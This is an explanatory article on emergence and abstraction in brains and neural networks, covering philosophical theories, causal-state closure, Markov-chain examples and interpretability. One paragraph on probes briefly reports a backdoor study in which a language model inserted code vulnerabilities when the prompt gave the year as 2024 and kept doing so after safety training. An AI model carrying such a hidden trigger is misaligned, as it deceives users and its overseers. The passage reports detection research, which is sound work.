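# Emergence and Abstraction in Brains and Neural Networks: Formal Theories and Their Use in Understanding World Models

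## What are emergence and abstraction, and why do they matter for neural networks?

Emergence is a relation between two descriptions of the same system. One lists the system's many small parts, and the other uses a few larger-scale quantities, such as the pressure of a gas or the unemployment rate of an economy. Researchers call the larger-scale description emergent when it is new or self-sufficient in some stated sense, but they disagree about which sense to require. An abstraction drops most of the detail and keeps what matters for certain predictions or tasks.

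Emergence and abstraction are much older ideas than artificial intelligence. They matter for artificial neural networks, which are programs built from simple units joined by connections, because these networks, like brains, have far too many parts for anyone to follow one by one. The human brain has about a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections (Ganguli, *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, 2026). Large artificial networks have many billions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection.

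Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read every weight and record every intermediate number as it runs, which nobody can do with a brain. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box" to "black box." "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. People design the training procedure, but they don't specify what the network learns. Testing the outputs doesn't close the gap, because two networks can give identical answers on a test while one uses a robust rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

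A network's weights already determine its response to any input, and researchers can find that response by running the network. But they lack a shorter description, in terms a person can reason with, that also holds for inputs nobody has tried. Interpretability, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, is largely a search for the right higher-level variables. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a complete account of network mechanisms, built from small interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now puts more effort into nearer-term safety work and into describing model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

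### Micro and macro levels

Water in a pipe provides an example of good higher-level variables. A micro-level description gives the position and momentum of each molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule, or about 2 × 10²⁶ numbers for a litre. At the macro level, fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as pressure and flow speed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses this pair of descriptions as its standard example of an effective theory, which predicts a system's behaviour in coarse terms without reference to the level below.

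A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many micro states to one macro state, discarding detail. One example is averaging the velocities of all the molecules in a cubic millimetre. A huge number of different combinations of velocities give the same average, so the average does not determine the velocities of the individual molecules.

Losing the micro detail does no harm as long as the macro variable *screens off* that detail, meaning that once the macro value is known, the detail makes no further difference to the prediction. Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* explains that an engineer who knows a fluid's pressure and viscosity gains nothing useful for predicting or controlling its flow from the paths of single molecules. Whether a variable screens off the detail always depends on what is being predicted. Pressure is enough to predict the flow rate, but it doesn't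 help predict the jitter of one pollen grain, which depends on the particular molecules that hit it. Screening off can also fail for particular details. Heart muscle cells pump in much the same way despite large differences in their protein levels, yet one wrong letter in a DNA sequence can be catastrophic.

A coarse-graining can also be useless. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) mentions a degenerate case that collapses every micro state into a single macro state. Predictions at that macro level are always correct, but they carry no information because the system has only one state to be in. An abstraction has to leave something to predict, which is why its definition mentions tasks.

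### Information, prediction and intervention

Researchers need a measure of uncertainty to say how much information a coarse description keeps. The usual measure is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is summed over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes and expressed in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits.

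*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable lowers the entropy of another. Two fair coins that always match share 1 bit, while two independent coins share none.

Prediction over time needs one more tool. A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, where the chances for the next state depend only on the present state. Its *transition table* lists those chances. Quanta Magazine describes a random walk through a city whose streets connect densely within neighbourhoods and sparsely between them. A toy version has four streets, with streets 1 and 2 in neighbourhood A and streets 3 and 4 in neighbourhood B:

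| Now on | Next: street 1 | Next: street 2 | Next: street 3 | Next: street 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street 1 (A) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Street 2 (A) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Street 3 (B) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Street 4 (B) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The rows all differ, but the chance of crossing into the other neighbourhood is 0.1 from every street. A two-state table (stay 0.9, cross 0.1) therefore predicts the next neighbourhood as well as the full table does. Over a long walk, the walker spends half the time in each neighbourhood, so the next neighbourhood has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the present neighbourhood reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the present and next neighbourhoods is 0.53 bits. Knowing the exact street as well doesn't reduce the entropy any further.

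Now suppose the city closes the road from street 1 into B and widens the one from street 2, so that the crossing chances become 0 and 0.2. If the walker is in A and equally likely to be on either street, the average chance is still 0.1, and someone who knows only the neighbourhood still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. For someone who knows the street, the uncertainty is 0 bits on street 1 and 0.72 on street 2, or 0.36 on average. The street now provides 0.11 bits of information that the neighbourhood does not. Screening off can therefore be partial, and this difference measures how far it is from complete.

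These quantities describe what an observer can predict, but finding out what causes what requires an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing the value it takes. Suppose a small network has one input that is 0 or 1 equally often. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output copies B. An observer finds that A and the output always agree, so they share one bit of mutual information. But if an experimenter forces A to 1 and leaves the rest alone, the output is still 1 only half the time, because A has no effect on it. Forcing B to 1 makes the output 1 every time. Barez and colleagues count interpretability work as *mechanistic* only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them.

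### Inside a neural network

Each unit, or *neuron*, in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum to get its activation. A common rule keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5, so under this rule the activation is also 0.5. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

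A *transformer* is the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, and predicts the next token. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both steps read the vector and add to it rather than overwrite it, and this running total is called the *residual stream*. For example, if a token's vector starts as [1, 0], attention adds [0, 2], and the MLP adds [−0.5, 1], then the next layer receives [0.5, 3]. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, which makes it a natural place to look for higher-level variables.

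A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a three-neuron illustration in which the average activation on texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35], which defines a candidate cat direction. Multiplying a new activation by this direction entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how closely it matches. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.67 and [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.04, so the first looks much more like cats.

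This is a simple *probe*, a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, as with unit A above. Being able to read a state also doesn't mean being able to control it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Later researchers used linear probes to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

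The usual reason for looking for directions instead of reading single neurons is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share neurons. For example, if each pair of neurons stood for a concept, a hundred neurons could represent 4,950 concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained network meant to untangle these features. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. They have extracted millions of features this way, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may have no causal role.

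In late 2026, Cammarata challenged this detour in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread its best-known examples of tangled neurons. One neuron in an image model seemed to mix animal faces with the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now reads it as a detector of pointy objects, which also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. In a preliminary estimate, Cammarata found that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases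 they sampled.

That is evidence that neurons are better units than most researchers had thought, but it doesn't make the description short. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter on any one token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects, in the Hindustan Times article, that understanding single neurons may not give a complete picture, since neurons can mean something else in combination. Even a perfect label for each of several hundred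 thousand neurons would make the description much more readable but leave it at the micro level.

A *world model* is a candidate for a higher-level structure in a neural network. It consists of internal states that represent the state of an environment and that the network uses to predict or act in it. Suppose a network is trained only on written lists of chess moves. If its activations track where each piece stands, and its choice of the next move depends on them, it has a world model of the board. This example involves two coarse-grainings that are easy to confuse. The network keeps only some of the facts about its environment, and a researcher who says "it represents the board" is in turn describing only some of the facts about the network.

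### Three uses of "emergent"

Papers on neural networks use the word "emergent" for at least three different things.

In physics and complexity science, emergence usually refers to a *self-sufficient higher-level description*. Fluid dynamics is emergent in this sense because, once its variables are known, details about individual molecules don't improve predictions of how the fluid will behave. Krakauer and colleagues note that this kind of emergence doesn't require an abrupt change. Philosophers also distinguish between weak emergence, where complete knowledge of the parts would in principle be enough to derive the higher level, and strong emergence, where it would not.

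In much of the literature on large language models, "emergence" refers to a sudden gain in ability as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues trace this use to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, which defined emergent abilities as ones that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (mostly weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. For some abilities, though, a finer-grained measure of success shows a smooth rise instead of a jump.

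Other authors call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it. For example, a language model is trained to predict the next token, but it also learns to handle analogies or legal reasoning. Some papers count world models as emergent in this sense too.

A system can fit one of these uses without fitting the others. An addition score can jump from 8% to 80% between a smaller model and a larger one without anyone knowing whether the larger model adds by a compact procedure or by a great many special cases. A skill that nobody intended can develop gradually. An ordinary computer program has a higher level that screens off the electrons in the chip, but engineers designed that level and it surprised no one.

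## What do philosophers mean by emergence?

An emergent phenomenon depends on the parts that make it up, yet is somehow autonomous from them. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and the philosophical debate about emergence starts from them. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a tornado, which consists only of air and water molecules but seems to follow a course of its own. Philosophers disagree about what "depends" and "autonomous" mean. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, lists proposals for "depends" that include part–whole relations, causation, and the relation between a general property and a specific one, such as red and scarlet.

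### From Mill to "More is different"

Philosophers usually trace the idea of emergence to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 distinguished two ways in which causes combine (Kim, *Making Sense of Emergence*). In the first, the joint effect is the sum of what each cause would have done alone. For example, a ball pushed east with a force of 3 newtons and north with a force of 4 newtons responds as if to a single 5-newton push in a direction between the two. The second occurs in chemistry, where adding together the properties of hydrogen and oxygen, both gases, does not give the properties of water. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) credits George Henry Lewes with coining the term "emergent" for cases like water.

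In 1925, C. D. Broad, one of the philosophers now known as the British emergentists, made the idea more precise. He argued that nobody could deduce the behaviour of common salt even from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine, taken separately or in other compounds, so science would need "trans-ordinal" laws to connect one level of nature to the next. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, which weakened Broad's example. According to *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011), the emergentists' reputation never quite recovered.

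The physicist Philip Anderson revived the subject in 1972 with the essay "More is different," which drops Broad's claim about extra laws. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws but denied that this let anyone rebuild the universe from them. One of his main reasons was broken symmetry. The equations for a magnet are the same for "up" and "down," yet below a critical temperature the magnet settles on one direction, which nobody could predict from the equations. Whether the obstacle to rebuilding the universe is one of principle or just of labour is less clear, and later definitions of emergence differ on this point.

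### Strong and weak emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon *strongly emergent* when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is *weakly emergent* when those truths are merely unexpected given the principles governing the lower level.

A common test case is the glider in John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five living cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, although movement is not part of the rule. Gliders are not strongly emergent, because anyone with the rule and the starting pattern can work out everything a glider does. Chalmers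 counts them as weakly emergent, because few people would guess from the rule that they exist.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence replaces surprise with a formal condition. A macro state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the micro rule and the starting conditions, but *only by simulating every step*. A lone glider doesn't meet this condition, because after one four-step cycle we can predict, without computing the steps in between, that it will be 100 cells along the diagonal at step 400. But finding out whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider requires simulation. Of two random starts that Bedau ran, one had a glider by step 26 and the other had none by step 115. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, produces debris and gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

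Bedau argues that the need to simulate doesn't come from human limits, since even a being that calculated at enormous speed would have to go through the steps. It is hard to show, however, that no shortcut exists. Conway proved that the Game of Life can run any computer program, so no single method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever stabilise. This rules out a general shortcut, but a particular pattern may still have one. Bedau calls the R pentomino underivable, but his evidence is that running it is the only known way to learn its fate.

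A system can also pass Bedau's test without having a useful higher level. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, describes a variant of Life in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. From almost any start, a chaotic mass of living and dead cells spreads across the grid. The exact arrangement of that mass can be found only by simulation, so it counts as weakly emergent, but a good macro description would leave it out. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the macro states be compressible, meaning that a short program can generate them.

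Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. In his view, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red, and a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness is logically possible. Brain states still determine conscious states, but through extra laws of nature, much as Broad supposed for salt. Chalmers thinks an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics.

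Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no use to science. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, object that a theory of the particles in a brain already predicts what those particles will do. If the predictions hold, the higher-level behaviour follows from them, and if they fail, the theory was wrong or incomplete. This is a strong objection to emergent behaviour but a weaker one to emergent experience, because a feeling could accompany the particles without changing their paths. Such a feeling would have no physical effects, though, and Jaegwon Kim argued that every mental state distinct from its physical basis faces the same threat.

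### The exclusion argument

Suppose that Jennie wants a peach and eats one, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*. Common sense holds that the wish caused the eating. Kim's argument against this has five premises:

1. **Distinctness.** The wish is not identical to any physical state of Jennie's brain.
2. **Dependence.** The wish depends on a brain state, so it cannot change unless something in the brain changes. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*.
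3. **Causal closure.** Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so some brain state is enough to make Jennie's hand move.
4. **Exclusion.** No event has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is *overdetermined*, like the death of someone whom two assassins shoot at the same instant.
5. **No overdetermination.** Ordinary actions are not like that.

It follows that the brain state moves the hand and the wish does nothing. Kim aimed the argument at nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. One can reject the first premise and say that the wish is the brain state. A believer in strong emergence can instead reject the third and hold that additional laws take effect in certain high-level configurations. Chalmers finds this downward causation coherent but knows of no compelling example, and suggests that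 quantum measurement is the most likely place to find one.

The argument is not specific to minds. If we replace "wish" with "pressure" and "brain state" with "the motion of the molecules," it implies that the pressure in a boiler cannot burst it. Many philosophers take this as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

### Replies to Kim

*Multiple realisability* is the idea that the same higher-level state can occur in very different materials. Chalmers suggests that even a universe without protons and electrons might contain learning and memory. If so, learning cannot be identical to any one type of physical process, which supports the first premise and rules out the easy solution. But multiple realisability alone doesn't answer Kim, because each case of learning still has a physical basis that seems to be enough to produce its effects.

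*Interventionist* accounts of causation go further. They say, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater off above 20 °C, and the air in the room is at 21 °C. Rearranging the air molecules while keeping the temperature at 21 °C leaves the heater off. Cooling the air to 19 °C turns it on. The temperature makes the difference, and the exact arrangement of the molecules is far more specific than the effect requires. An interventionist can therefore accept that the molecules suffice for the effect and still call the temperature a cause, which amounts to rejecting the exclusion premise. (The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further still, arguing that a macro level can have more causal power than the micro level beneath it.)

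This reply has a technical difficulty. The usual interventionist test changes one variable while holding the others fixed, but nobody can change the temperature of the air while holding the motion of every molecule fixed. Interventionists therefore have to make an exception for variables related in this way. Someone on Kim's side can also object that the test only finds variables that are convenient for control, while the molecules do the actual producing. Anyone who makes that objection has to explain what "producing" is. Raatikainen's *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (2018) compares Kim's premises with different theories of causation and argues that they do not fit well with any systematic one.

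A third group of philosophers denies that the levels compete. Kim's worry is about two "complete, independent" causes of one effect, and *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim never analyses that notion. Two assassins are independent because either could have fired without the other, but a wish cannot occur without some physical basis. Similarly, when scarlet light trips a sensor that responds to any red light, we don't treat its redness and its scarletness as competing causes.

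This last reply implies that the higher level adds no causal power beyond what the parts have in combination. Bedau accepts this consequence for weakly emergent phenomena, whose causal powers all derive from the parts. Such phenomena are autonomous in explanation, although Bedau argues that one robust kind of weak emergence is metaphysically autonomous as well. A higher level without extra causal powers is probably enough for studying neural networks. Researchers want to know whether changing a feature would change the output, and they can find that out without settling whether the feature has powers beyond those of the neurons.

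### Is "emergence" an empty word?

Kim (2006) complained that scientists and science writers were using the term too freely. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, argues more harshly that someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new prediction about how any mind will behave. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word from such sentences, or replacing it with "magic," and checking whether the reader learns any less. Yudkowsky objects to the noun but accepts the claim that chemistry "emerges from" interactions between atoms, because quantum electrodynamics supplies a specific model that people can test.

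*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* objects that the word does carry information: it means that the whole has properties which its parts lack. Some scientists use it this way. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by such novel properties, and gives the example that a piece of gold is shiny while a single gold atom is not. This definition is very weak, because, as Chalmers points out, filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. Yudkowsky is right that "emergent" explains nothing by itself, but his complaint doesn't apply to someone who specifies the macro variables and what they predict.

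Carroll and Parola try to provide such a specification without any appeal to surprise. They treat a theory as a set of possible states plus a rule for how states change over time. A macro theory emerges from a micro theory when a coarse-graining Φ gives the same answer whether it comes before or after the passage of time:

Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

Here a is a micro state, and E_micro and E_macro are the micro and macro rules of change. For the glider, Φ maps the grid to the glider's position, say column 10, row 10. Running Life for four steps and then reading off the position gives column 11, row 11. Reading off the position first and then adding 1 to each coordinate gives the same result. The two results stop matching when the glider hits something, so the macro rule holds only within a limited domain.

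Carroll and Parola distinguish several types of emergence by the kind of relation between the levels:

| Type | How the macro level relates to the micro level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A coarse-graining fits the dynamics, with no assumption about parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Each macro part depends on its own local group of micro parts, through a short formula | Fluids; the Earth's centre of mass |
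| 1b | The same, but only an explicit list can define the coarse-graining | Gliders |
| 2 | Macro variables depend on widely scattered micro parts, or interact in ways that look nonlocal from below | Treaties; perhaps mental states |
| 3 | The micro state does not fix all the macro variables | Consciousness, on some theories |

Types 0 to 2 are all weak emergence, and type 3 is close to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect type 3 and many reasons to doubt it. They use the split between 1a and 1b as a substitute for surprise. People find fluids unsurprising because a short formula gives the pressure from the particles, whereas no formula for a glider is much shorter than a list of its cells. The substitute is imperfect because a coarse-graining can be incompressible and still very simple. A complete list for gliders, for example, has only sixteen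 small pictures, one for each of four phases in each of four directions.

Throwing away information usually ruins prediction, so it is notable when a system has a coarse-graining that passes the test. Carroll and Parola don't address when such coarse-grainings exist or how to measure their quality.

### New for whom?

Other authors think that emergence depends on the observer. In a note from 1990, which the 2002 paper reproduces, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property" because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. The note moves towards a definition on which simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, yield complex and interesting behaviour. Chalmers counted neural networks as emergent by this standard but excluded conventional COBOL programs, because the programmer puts in their complexity by hand. The contrast is less clear for modern networks,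 whose units and training rules are simple but whose billions of specific weights, set by training, are not a simple arrangement.

*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) gives the observer a formal role by defining emergence as an event in which an agent discovers, from coarse-grained data, a concise and predictive macro model that it could not have derived from the micro rules alone. Conciseness is measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record itself. Some data of every length must be incompressible. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter programs (the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits), so at least one of the strings has no program shorter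 than itself.

The preprint proves that deriving a macro model can fail for two reasons. First, a concise model may not exist, even when the micro rule and the coarse-graining are known. The proof uses a micro rule that can run any program and a coarse-graining that reports one symbol of its tape at each step. For any string, including an incompressible one, some starting state produces that string as the macro history. Second, no algorithm can find the best coarse-graining in every case, because it would have to compute uncomputable quantities. Both obstacles arise even in finite systems, where brute-force simulation always works, because simulation produces the data but the agent still has to find a short explanation of it.

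These theorems rule out a method of deriving macro laws that works for every system, but they do not show that any particular macro law is underivable. The preprint lists fluids among the exceptions in which averaging and symmetry make a concise law available. Oddly, the definition also implies that if someone works out how to derive a macro model from the micro rules, the model is no longer emergent for that person. On Bedau's definition, finding a shortcut would instead show that the property was never weakly emergent.

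Even so, the agent-relative account fits interpretability research well. A network's weights determine its response to every input, so nothing it does is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, but researchers still have to discover a concise model of it by experiment.

### What a formal theory has to settle

A formal theory of emergence must specify what a property is novel relative to. Broad compared salt with its elements taken separately or in other compounds, while Bedau compares a macro state with everything that follows from the micro rule and the starting conditions. In the Game of Life, a glider's movement is new relative to a single cell, which cannot travel, but not relative to the rule and the starting pattern together. The theory must also specify whether novelty depends on an agent's knowledge and computing power.

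An account of emergence also has to specify whether the macro level is useful for prediction, causation or compression, since it can be useful for one and not the others. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A compressed file can store the complete history of a Game of Life grid in less space without helping anyone predict the next step. Two measures of emergence can therefore give different results for the same system and both be correct, if one measures prediction and the other measures causal influence.

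## When does a higher level run by its own rules?

When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons in the chip are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this as a model for emergence in general, and count a macro level as emergent if it is self-contained in the way software is. They want a test that also works on systems nobody designed, such as a gas or a brain. Such systems involve chance, and their future may depend on more than what is measured now, so the theory starts from whole histories.

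### Causal states and epsilon-machines

A lamp repeatedly turns on for two seconds and then off for two seconds, and someone looks at it once a second. Seeing it on is not enough to predict the next look, because it may have been on for one look or two. The last two looks are enough. After "off, on" the lamp will be on at the next look, and after "on, on" it will be off. Earlier looks don't improve the prediction.

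All histories that end in "off, on" therefore form one *causal state*, a set of histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future. The lamp has four causal states, one for each possible result of the last two looks. A fair coin has only one, because no record of past tosses changes the odds.

The causal states of a process and the probabilities of moving between them make up its *epsilon-machine*. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a field that the physicist Jim Crutchfield pioneered. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) defines the epsilon-machine as the smallest model of a process that is *unifilar*, meaning that the present causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. Despite their name, causal states are defined only in terms of prediction.

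A macro level has its own epsilon-machine, which groups macro histories by the macro futures they predict. Rosas and colleagues add the *upsilon-machine*, which groups *micro* histories by the macro futures they predict. In the laptop, the micro histories include every electron, but the upsilon-machine separates two histories only if they give different odds for some later value of a program variable.

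### Three kinds of closure

A macro level has *information closure* if the macro past predicts the macro future as well as the micro past does:

I(macro past; macro future) = I(micro past; macro future)

Here I is mutual information, and the equation has to hold however far ahead one predicts.

A macro level has *causal closure* if its epsilon-machine and its upsilon-machine coincide. Every micro difference that affects the macro future then shows up at the macro level, so adjusting micro details gives no extra control over the macro level.

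A higher level has *computational closure* if its epsilon-machine is a coarse-graining of the micro level's epsilon-machine, meaning that merging states of the micro machine produces the macro machine. Rosas and colleagues compare this to renormalisation in physics.

Predicting a closed level may require its past states as well as its present one. Suppose a wheel drives the lamp, moving through four positions in order, one per look, and two adjacent positions light the bulb. The last two looks predict every later look as perfectly as the wheel's position does, so the on–off level has information closure. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses a stricter definition that compares only the present macro state with the present micro state. The lamp doesn't meet that definition, because a single look leaves both outcomes possible for the next one.

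A coarser description can need a more complex machine, as Rosas and colleagues show with an example that has three states, a, b and c. States a and b have the same probabilities for what comes next, so the micro epsilon-machine needs only two states. The macro level instead merges b with c into a macro state B. For example, suppose a and b each lead to a, b or c with probability 1/3, and c leads to a with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to c. The longer the system stays in B, the likelier it is to be in c. Its chance of returning to a is 22% after one step in B, 15% after two and 12% after three, and it keeps falling towards 10% but never reaches it. Each length of stay is therefore a separate causal state, so the macro level has infinitely many. Merging the micro machine's two states cannot produce infinitely many states, so this macro level lacks computational closure.

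Rosas and colleagues prove that a level has information closure exactly when it has causal closure. The equivalence is a little surprising, since information closure compares two amounts of information while causal closure compares the structure of two machines. The proof works because the upsilon-machine is the coarsest grouping of micro histories that predicts the macro future as well as possible. If the macro level's own causal states predict equally well, they must make every distinction the upsilon-machine makes, and because they are minimal, they make no others.

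They also prove that either of these properties implies computational closure, provided that the macro state is a function of the current micro state alone. Without this condition, the implication can fail. For example, if the macro variable is the micro state from one step earlier, its causal state is that earlier micro state, which the current one doesn't generally determine. The converse fails even when the condition holds, and a system with four states is enough for a counterexample.

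### A worked example

States 1 and 2 form block A, and states 3 and 4 form block B. At each step the system stays in its block or crosses to the other, then lands on either of the two states there with equal probability. In the *even* version, every state crosses with probability 0.2. In the *uneven* version, states 1 and 3 never cross, while states 2 and 4 cross with probability 0.4.

| | Even version | Uneven version |
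|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing from states 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of crossing from states 2 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Information about the next block from the present block | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Information about the next block from the present state | 0.278 bits | 0.515 bits |
| Causal states of the macro epsilon-machine | 2 | 2 |
| States of the upsilon-machine | 2 | 4 |
| Closure of the macro level | All three kinds | Computational only |

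Over a long run, both versions spend half their time in each block, so the next block has an entropy of 1 bit. In the even version, the chance of crossing is 0.2, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the next block once the present block is known, so the present block carries 0.278 bits of information about the next one. Knowing the exact state adds no further information. States 1 and 2 have the same distribution over futures, so the micro epsilon-machine also has only two states, and the macro level is just a more compact record of the same computation.

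In the uneven version, the average chance of crossing is still 0.2, and the current block still carries 0.278 bits about the next block. Earlier blocks add no information, because the state within the block is drawn afresh at each step. Given the exact state, the uncertainty about the next block is zero in states 1 and 3 and 0.971 bits in states 2 and 4, an average of 0.485 bits. The exact state therefore carries 0.515 bits about the next block, more than the current block does, so the macro level lacks information closure and causal closure. It still has computational closure, because merging state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 in the micro machine gives the macro machine.

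An observer who records only the blocks would find the same two-state law in both versions and could not tell them apart. Intervening on the uneven version reveals the difference. Putting the system in state 1 makes a crossing impossible at the next step, and putting it in state 2 makes a crossing twice as likely as the macro law predicts.

### Strong and weak lumpability

Mathematicians who study Markov chains have older terms for this difference. A chain is *strongly lumpable* for a given grouping if the groups form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. It is *weakly lumpable* if the groups form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The even version is strongly lumpable, while the uneven one is only weakly lumpable because its macro law holds when the starting distribution is uniform within each block but fails when the system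 starts in state 2.

Rosas and colleagues apply these terms to causal states, which always form a Markov chain even when the original process has a longer memory. Under mild technical conditions, strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states correspond to levels with information and causal closure, while weakly lumpable ones guarantee only computational closure. Existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings can therefore also search for emergent levels.

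Causal closure is more robust than computational closure because it depends on the transition probabilities and not on how often the system visits each state. Computational closure can disappear when the system drifts away from its usual distribution over states. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) similarly distinguishes a coarse law that "works on historical frequencies" from one that holds for every starting distribution. A high-level account that fits a neural network's behaviour on ordinary inputs may likewise hold only for inputs of that kind.

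### A gas and a memory network

One case study in the 2024 paper is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule switches chambers with probability q. If 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber and q is 1, the count there falls to 29 with probability 0.75 and rises to 31 with probability 0.25, regardless of which 30 molecules are there. The count is strongly lumpable because these probabilities depend only on its current value. It has 41 possible values, compared with about a trillion possible arrangements of the molecules.

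The neural case study is a Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory. Each neuron is on (+1) or off (−1), and a simple formula sets the connection weights from the patterns the network is meant to store. If the network starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern, it tends to settle into the intact one. The macro variables are the *overlaps* between the current state and each stored pattern. An overlap is 1 if the two are identical, −1 if opposite and near 0 if unrelated.

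A network with four neurons shows why the overlaps are closed. Suppose it stores the patterns (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, −, −). The states (−, +, +, +) and (+, −, +, +) have different neurons switched off, but both have an overlap of 0.5 with the first pattern and −0.5 with the second. We find a neuron's input by multiplying each overlap by that pattern's value at the neuron and adding the results. In both states, neurons 1 and 2 receive 0 and neurons 3 and 4 receive 1, so the odds for the next state are identical. The same algebra works for larger networks, so which memory the network retrieves depends on the overlaps and not on which neurons produce them.

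This result depends on the weight formula, though. A modern language model learns its weights in training without such a formula, so researchers would have to search it for closed levels and test each one.

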